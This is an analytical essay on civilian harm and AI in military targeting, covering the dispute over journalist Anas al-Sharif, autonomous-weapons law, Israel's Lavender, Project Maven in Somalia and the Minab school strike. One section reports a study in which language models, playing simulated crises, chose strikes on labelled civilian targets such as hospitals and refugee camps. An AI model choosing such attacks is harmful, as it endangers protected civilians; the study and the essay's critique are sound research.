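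According to the Institute for War and Peace Reporting (IWPR), the IDF supported this claim by releasing images of what it said were Hamas personnel lists, training records, phone directories and salary documents. A spokesman also posted photographs that appeared to show al-Sharif with the Hamas leaders Yahya Sinwar and Khalil al-Hayya. Another spokesman said that al-Sharif was an active member of Hamas's military wing when he died, according to The Algemeiner's *Mounting Evidence Reveals Al Jazeera ‘Journalist’ Anas Al-Sharif’s Extensive Hamas Ties*.

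The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), an American press-freedom organisation, does not consider this evidence credible. CPJ's *Anas al-Sharif* calls the images "clearly not original documents". Al Jazeera had dismissed the allegations as "baseless" when the IDF first made them against al-Sharif and five colleagues in October 2024. Al-Sharif himself told CPJ that Israel was accusing him because his coverage damaged its image. CPJ records that, from November 2023, Israeli officers called him and told him to stop reporting and leave northern Gaza.

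In *When Al Jazeera "journalists" are Hamas terrorists*, Fox, a former British Army officer, finds the evidence substantial and calls al-Sharif "an entirely legitimate target". The images alone cannot establish whether the documents are genuine or forged. The New Arab's *Al Jazeera rejects 'baseless' Israeli accusations over slain Gaza journalist Anas al-Sharif* raises the possibility that the documents refer to another man with the same name. Independent experts would need to examine the files themselves and find out where and how soldiers obtained them.

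Documents that were genuine and about the right man would still have to show that he had a fighting role. Commanding a rocket cell would be enough, but posing for a photograph with Hamas leaders or having once worked in its press office would not. *CPJ says journalists 'must never be targeted in war'* reports that local journalists told the news agency AFP that al-Sharif had once publicised events for a Hamas communication office. A salary from Hamas would also prove little by itself, because Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing.

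His role would also have had to be current in August 2025. NPR (2025) asked the Israeli military when the lists were made, how up to date they were, and whether it could show that al-Sharif had served as a fighter since the war began. The military declined to provide further information. One of the published documents was from 2023 and could have been as out of date as the database entry for the school in Minab.

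The Columbia Journalism Review points out that whether the killing was a war crime depends on whether the commanders reasonably believed, on the information available to them, that the strike was lawful, not on what the IDF says in public. The commanders may have had better evidence than the public has seen. In the similar case of the journalist Hamza al-Dahdouh, the IDF said it could not disclose its intelligence without exposing its sources. That is a plausible reason for secrecy, but it gives outsiders no reason to believe the accusation. A court could examine the evidence in private.

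The strength of the evidence also depends on how analysts found it. *Gazawood*, by the press-freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders, cites a report by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call about a secret military intelligence unit whose task was to find links between Gaza's journalists and Hamas. After nearly two decades of Hamas rule, many reporters who had never fought would have a relative, an old job or a photograph that a determined search would link to Hamas. Al-Sharif's name would be stronger evidence if analysts found it while looking for rocket commanders than if they found it while looking for something against him.

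The IDF had accused al-Sharif ten months before it killed him, so it had time to check. Officers' wish to silence him would not have made him a civilian if he commanded a rocket cell, but it is a reason to demand better proof that he did. Even if he was a lawful target, the attackers had to weigh the expected deaths of the other people in the tent, including journalists, against the military gain, and consider whether they could attack him somewhere else. The IDF's announcement did not mention the other people in the tent.

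### Who is on the lists of dead journalists

By August 2026, CPJ had counted 207 Palestinian journalists killed by Israeli forces in Gaza since 7 October 2023, according to Mednick. CPJ defines journalists broadly as people who report news or comment on public affairs in any medium, and it also lists media workers, such as drivers and technicians. GICJ, a human rights organisation in Geneva, notes that UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, has defined journalists for its statistics as professionals hired by media organisations. A strict reading of that definition could exclude Moaz Abu Taha, a freelancer who died on the stairs at Nasser Hospital.

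The largest dispute is over people with ties to armed groups. In June 2024, CPJ's list had at least 103 names from Gaza. Davies and colleagues found that about 30% of the journalists on the list at that time had worked for outlets affiliated with or closely tied to Hamas. The Algemeiner's *Hamas Documents Aren't Substantiation* cites the researcher David Collier, who concluded that half of those on the list were affiliated with banned groups. Neither figure is an estimate of how many were fighters. Taking everyone who worked for al-Aqsa off the list would exclude people the ICRC regards as civilians.

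The list would be a more accurate count of civilian journalists without people who had a combat role, but CPJ and the IDF disagree about who had one. The IDF says Hamza al-Dahdouh had been a deputy commander in a Palestinian Islamic Jihad rocket unit. CPJ considers the claim unsubstantiated and classifies his death as murder, its category for deliberate killings of journalists.

A journalist's inclusion on a list of those killed also does not show that the attacker knew the person was a journalist. CPJ listed Noor-Eldeen under "motive confirmed" in Refworld's *Journalists Killed in 2007* (2008), although the helicopter crew apparently mistook his camera for a weapon. CPJ uses this category for deaths it can connect to a journalist's work, including deaths on dangerous assignments. Reporters Without Borders separately counts journalists in Gaza who died while working or because of their work,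 and this count is much lower than its total for journalists killed there.

An Israeli official attributed the high number of journalists killed to the scale of the bombing, which has killed many people in every profession. Researchers could test that explanation by comparing journalists' death rate with that of other adults of the same age and sex in the same places. They would need to know how many journalists were working in Gaza, counted using the same definition of "journalist" that was used for the dead.

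## Arguments, tests and strike records on AI in targeting

An analyst who suspects a reporter belongs to Hamas has to go through the reporter's calls, contacts and old jobs. Software can run a similar search on everyone in Gaza, and armies now use programs to find people and buildings to attack.

A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets, and a person decides whether to attack them. Once someone has switched on an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without a further human decision when its sensors detect something that fits a general description, such as the radar signature of a type of tank. The definition in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) includes landmines and naval guns that automatically shoot down missiles.

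The ICRC leaves decision-support systems out of that paper, and a treaty on autonomous weapons might leave them out too. In November 2026, states at a UN conference were deciding whether to negotiate one. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, explains that the UN definition covers only systems that both select a target and strike it. It would not cover Israel's Lavender or the American Project Maven, which suggest targets to people. Yet an officer who approves a suggestion within seconds may add very little judgement of his own.

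### The human judgement the law asks for

The ICRC points out that the law of war places its duties on people. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, for example, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify targets. Someone who switches on an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly whom it will strike, or when or where. To follow the law, that person would have to judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area where it operates and for as long as it runs.

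In the ICRC's view, he can do this only if the weapon attacks things whose legal status is unlikely to change in the meantime, such as tanks, military radars and warships. A utility truck that soldiers have borrowed is a lawful target only while they are using it, and a weapon searching for such trucks might find one full of fleeing civilians.

People are harder still to classify, because their status can change within seconds. A soldier putting down his rifle and one raising his to fire may produce similar sensor readings. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since some states treat it as surrender and others as a request to talk. The ICRC, which reissued its paper with a summary in March 2026, wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people, along with any whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The treaty would allow other autonomous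 weapons only against objects that are military by nature and only where there are no civilians. It would also limit how long and how widely they operate, and require effective human supervision.

Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that critics of these weapons misunderstand the law, which requires the person using a weapon to direct it at lawful targets, take feasible precautions and avoid excessive harm to civilians. The weapon itself doesn't have to tell a soldier from a farmer, which a rifle can't do either. A machine with poor judgement might therefore be lawful to use against tanks in a desert but unlawful to use in a town.

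Wood also thinks critics exaggerate how much a machine would have to understand. Soldiers who want to surrender must show this clearly, so a weapon only has to recognise accepted signals, such as dropping a rifle and raising both hands. As for the wounded, the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them. A pilot strafing a trench cannot see who is unconscious, and Wood would allow for the limits of a machine's sensors in the same way.

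That last step could reward an army for sending a weapon that detects less. The duty to take precautions limits this problem, since an attacker must use a more discriminating weapon when one is available and would be effective. The ICRC adds that sending large numbers of machines that can't recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers may amount to fighting so as to leave no survivors, which the law forbids.

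Wood's main example is an enemy command centre with five to ten civilians inside, mostly cleaners and secretaries. The centre is important enough that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms would kill the soldiers, but it would also shoot three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that the attacker may use the drone and would break the law by choosing the bomb.

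The ICRC would object to how the drone kills the cleaner. It considers each time an autonomous weapon selects and strikes a person to be an attack, which begins when someone activates the weapon. On that view, the officer who sent the drone attacked a civilian, knowing that this would probably happen. Wood answers that a machine only executes a process. In Wood's view, the officer makes the only attack, aims it at the command centre, and kills the cleaner incidentally, as he would with a bomb.

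If the bomb is the alternative, the civilians are better off with the drone, and Wood's conclusion is hard to reject. But his example depends on a building that the attacker may lawfully destroy and on nearly everyone inside it being a soldier. The drone shoots about half the civilians it meets, so in the earlier town of 50 fighters and 950 civilians, it would shoot about 475 of the civilians. The town would also have no command centre to attack, so the people themselves would be the targets.

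When fighters wear no uniforms, Wood comes much closer to the ICRC's position. He concedes that machines will often be unable to recognise a lookout, a person directing mortar fire by phone, someone carrying supplies to a fighting unit or someone planting a bomb. He suggests programming weapons to treat such people as civilians until there is conclusive evidence that they are taking a direct part in hostilities. A machine could still attack someone it detected aiming a weapon at friendly troops.

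Wood thinks this would rarely hit anyone the law protects. He is probably right about most battles, but a villager fighting off soldiers who have come to loot his house also aims a rifle at them, and the ICRC's guidance says he keeps his protection. A human soldier might also shoot him by mistake. The remaining disagreement is about whether to ban machines that attack people or let commanders judge each use. A ban would rule out some uses that might spare civilians, as in the command centre. Letting commanders decide means trusting them to admit when a weapon is not good enough for where they want to use it.

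### What better sensors would not settle

In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing paper for a UN meeting of experts, Suchman (2016) argued that even a machine whose sensors recognised uniforms perfectly would fail where fighters don't wear them. Additional Protocol I defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer no features to look for.

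Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied computing for decades, argues that legal rules rely on the people who apply them to understand the situation. Soldiers call this understanding situational awareness. No rule can list in advance everything that might be relevant. A neighbour of Naiz Mohamed would have known without a rule that farmers there clear silt from their trenches.

She also draws on the computer scientist David Parnas, who criticised the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. Tests in a simulator can show that software meets its specification, but not that the specification fits the conditions of a war, especially against enemies who are trying to defeat the software.

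Part of this argument is out of date. Suchman wrote that AI had made no progress on situational awareness in open-ended settings, and she thought designers must spell out unambiguously when a machine should act. Language models now interpret open-ended descriptions without such rules. If told that two people were digging beside a field, a current model could easily suggest that they were repairing a trench. The soldiers in Paktika, who were far from home, don't seem to have taken that possibility seriously enough.

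Suggesting an explanation is easier than knowing whether it is true. People who build or test AI for targeting need examples in which the truth is known, and armies often lack them. If an army's records count every dead man as a fighter, software trained on those records will make the same mistake, but will still score well when tested on more of them.

Better sensors would deal with some objections to autonomous weapons. A drone with a good enough camera would not mistake a mop for a rifle, and would see a soldier raise his hands. But no camera can show whom a man on a roof is phoning, whether a driver knows about the bomb in his vehicle, or what job someone does for Hamas. Phone records or informants might help establish these facts, and a machine could use that evidence too if someone supplied it.

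The ICRC's worry that a person's status may change after a weapon is activated is also partly technical. A weapon that reassessed each person just before firing could detect some of those changes. Reassessment would not resolve the objection that a human must make the judgement, which would apply however few mistakes the machine made.

That objection would be hard to defend if a machine clearly killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, since the rules exist largely to protect civilians. Article 57 makes people responsible for planning and deciding on attacks, but it doesn't settle how specific their decisions must be. Artillery crews, for example, seldom choose individual victims. So far, there is little public evidence that any machine judges hidden status better than a careful person does, so the case for keeping a human decision can rest on this lack of evidence as well as on principle.

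### Language models in a simulated war

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Drinkall, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested a different part of military decision-making. Three language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1, each played 30 simulations of an international crisis that began in the air. All three companies had contracts with the US Defense Department, which has been buying language models for planning and decision support.

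In each simulation, one model controlled six invented countries for 14 turns. On each turn, every country could take three actions from a menu of 30, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. Another program summarised what had happened before the next turn began. Drinkall set ten of each model's simulations in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

The menu offered five military targets, five civilian ones (such as a hospital and a refugee camp) and five "dual-use" ones (such as a bridge and a power plant). Drinkall counted strikes on civilian and dual-use targets. He also gave each of these targets a casualty value, based on the average number of civilians killed in three real attacks on similar places. The bridge had a value of 5 and the hospital 210. He then calculated the average value of the strikes a model chose, and the highest value it chose in each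 simulation.

| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The only statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. The models did not differ significantly in dual-use strikes, which may be lawful depending on how the enemy uses the target and how much harm the attack would do. The region made little difference overall. Across all three models, the average casualty value of a strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so the models chose strikes that would cause more civilian deaths as the crisis went on.

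Six countries taking three actions each per turn over 14 turns make up to 252 choices. Civilian strikes were therefore about 1.4% of LLaMA-3.1's choices and 0.4% of Gemini-2.5's. A military planner who proposed bombing a refugee camp at even the lower rate, about once in 250 suggestions, would be dismissed.

Drinkall acknowledges that the menu may have encouraged violence, because half of its options were strikes. He also did not have people play the same game, so nobody can say whether the models were more or less restrained than human players. The models he tested are now well behind the best available ones, so the results are weak evidence of how today's models would behave.

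The benchmark also does not test whether a model can judge a person's status. The refugee camp was labelled as one in the menu, so a model that bombed it had not misidentified it. Drinkall measured whether models would choose to attack protected places, whereas the soldiers in Paktika and Kunar did not know that the people they were attacking were protected. A model could therefore refuse to attack every labelled civilian target and still report to an officer that a man with a sickle was probably armed.

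Researchers could test how well a model judges status by giving it files on real people whose status investigators later established and asking for the probability that each person was a fighter. The files would have to contain only what soldiers knew at the time. They would also have to include correctly identified fighters as well as mistakes, or a model could do well by calling everyone a civilian. The test would show whether the model gave too much weight to age and sex, and whether it asked for the facts that would have settled the person's status. Giving the same files to officers would supply the human comparison that Drinkall lacked.

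### Lavender's list

Israeli officers who used Lavender have described it as a system for judging people's status. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and published their accounts in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. They said Lavender drew on surveillance data about most of Gaza's population and scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned the characteristics of known members and looked for other people who shared them.

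Abraham also cites a book by an Israeli intelligence commander about building a system of this kind. Its examples of suspicious characteristics include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Moving often would hardly distinguish a fighter from anyone else in a war that drove most of Gaza's people from their homes, though these cues might be useful in peacetime.

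Early in the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said the army approved wide use of its lists after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. So the well-known error rate of about 10% seems to be the share of people on the list who were wrongly included, rather than the share of all civilians who were wrongly flagged. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 would have been wrong.

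The true number of civilians could be higher, because the staff checked whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which is not the same as having a continuous combat function. One source said that the data used to train Lavender included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry whom he did not consider militants. Another recalled that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. An error rate measured with one definition and one cut-off score would not apply if either changed.

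The army could also locate the wrong person when it had the correct name, because it used phones to find its targets. According to one officer, people in Gaza often gave their phones to a relative or somebody else.

The officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in those roles. At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The check would catch a woman whom the system had listed by mistake, but not a policeman or a man who had bought a fighter's old phone. Like the people who deferred to a robot's random advice in the experiments, the reviewers had little independent evidence for disagreeing.

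The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. The denial conflicts with the officers' account of the scores. Both accounts of the review process could be partly true, since the military was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did.

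The officers' description of hurried reviews seems credible to me because there were six of them, they had used the system themselves, and some of what they said reflected badly on their own conduct. However, they were anonymous, and nobody outside the military has examined the system. The 10% figure is less certain, because outsiders don't know how the staff chose the sample or what evidence convinced them that someone was affiliated with Hamas. The logs of how long reviewers spent on each name, and the files from the sample, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

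### Project Maven and the strikes in Somalia

The US military began using AI to find targets several years earlier. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* describes how Project Maven, set up by the Pentagon in 2017, uses computer vision to find and track targets in video, satellite images and radar data. Google pulled out of the project in 2018 after protests. Palantir, an American data company, then took its place and built the Maven Smart System, which combines the different sources on one screen.

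*Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) study for the monitoring group Airwars, describes an attack during the 2019 raid on the compound of the Islamic State's leader in Barisha, Syria. Most American surveillance was pointed at the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat later told NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The military rejected his claim of civilian harm and has never released the results of a second review.

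If Barakat is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road. It could not identify the passengers as farm workers with pumpkin seeds and coffee. Because it found a vehicle that everybody else had missed, a commander had to make another decision about status in the middle of a raid, and a better detector could lead to more such decisions.

Shabibi learned of Maven's role from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, who also reports that the military introduced Maven in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars had been counting alleged American strikes there for years, and Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures:

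| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the increase in strikes, from 64 to 153, or 2.4 times as many. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from one in seven (about nine strikes) to one in five (about 31). But even if the risk of each strike had stayed the same, chance would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time.

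Any of several other changes could also have increased both the number of strikes and the risk of each one. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let less senior officers approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Because the new rules came before Maven, some strikes in the "before" period took place under them, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

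In an article that predates the study, The Intercept (2025) linked a tripling of attacks in Somalia to the relaxed rules. Later strike numbers support that explanation. Task & Purpose, an American military news site, cites Airwars figures of 219 strikes in Trump's first term and 51 under Biden, even though Maven expanded under Biden. The number of strikes seems to have depended more on who was president than on the military's software.

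Software and policy could also have had a combined effect. Maven's purpose was to find more targets and speed up attacks. Looser rules let officers attack more of the people they found, and Maven may have helped them find more people. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these effects. Researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely says which strikes used it.

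The study is better evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes safer. If Maven had greatly reduced mistaken attacks, the share of strikes that harmed civilians would probably have fallen, but it did not. The looser rules could still have masked a modest benefit. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is "critical" to protecting civilians in war, but Shabibi found no evidence that it had reduced harm.

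According to Manson, the first Maven models correctly detected fewer than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain and difficult conditions, and at times fewer than 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. The figures are also old, and they measure how well the models found objects such as vehicles, which is much easier than working out who is inside.

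The US military doesn't always know whether it used AI in a strike. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, described 85 strikes for which computer vision had helped find targets. Airwars asked whether they included the one that killed a student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Central Command first said there was "no indication" that AI had played any part, then said it had "no way of knowing" whether that strike was among the 85. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that the military admitted only months later that the strike had probably killed civilians, and confirmed the death of one man in 2025.

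Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found that they did not examine the technology used to choose targets. Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, told The Independent that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in a strike. A commander also needs to know this before the strike, to judge whether two pieces of evidence are independent. If an analyst saw a "suspicious vehicle" only because the software had marked it that way, the analyst's opinion adds little. The standard report that the RAND researchers proposed for cases of civilian harm could record what the software suggested and what else the officers had checked.

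### The school in Minab

The strike on the school in Minab came on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran. Vision of Humanity, a website run by an Australian research institute, reports that US forces hit 1,000 targets that day and more than 13,000 by 9 April. It says that the Maven Smart System is central to the military's use of AI, and the technology is meant to cut the time needed for targeting decisions from days to seconds.

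Central Command's preliminary assessment offers the most direct evidence of AI's part in the strike. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the assessment found that the site's entry on American intelligence maps was out of date and that the site had been put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. On 11 March, however, The New York Times reported that officials said new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to "human error in wartime".

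These accounts are compatible. A program could have put the school on a list because a database labeled it a Revolutionary Guard facility. The mistake would have begun with the people who failed to update the database, and a human planner using the same entry would probably have listed the school too. But the program would have passed the mistake on, and officers may have trusted the list too much because a machine had produced it.

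Software may also have searched recent images and wrongly classified the building as military, or people may have chosen the site and software only ranked it among other targets. The database was outdated, which makes reliance on old data a more likely explanation than a failure of image recognition. The public evidence does not establish which program produced the list, what data it used or how long anyone spent reviewing the school's entry. The United States used AI widely in the war, but that does not show that AI caused this strike.

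The human failures are clearer, if the unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg are right. Some analysts had noticed the playground, but nobody corrected the database, and planners apparently approved the site without comparing its entry with a recent image. The doubt rule for schools should have protected the building as soon as anyone saw the playground.

If each check took half an hour, 63 people could have rechecked all 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift. Planners presumably chose most of the first day's targets before the war began, which would have left time for the checks. Central Command might have caught the error without the cuts to its civilian-harm staff, but analysts had already noticed the playground, and that did not prevent the strike.

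Errors in a target database become more dangerous as an army attacks more of its entries. If one entry in 1,000 were a civilian building that someone had failed to relabel, a campaign against 50 targets would probably hit no such buildings. A campaign against 13,000 would hit about 13, unless somebody checked the entries first. Software that lists targets faster without speeding up the checks therefore makes such strikes more likely, even if the software itself makes no mistakes.

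Software could also have helped to save the school. A program that compared each database entry with the latest satellite images might well have flagged that a listed military facility had a playground and sports markings. This is much easier than judging what a man with a shovel intends, because all the necessary evidence was visible from above. An officer would still have had to read the warning and take the school off the list.
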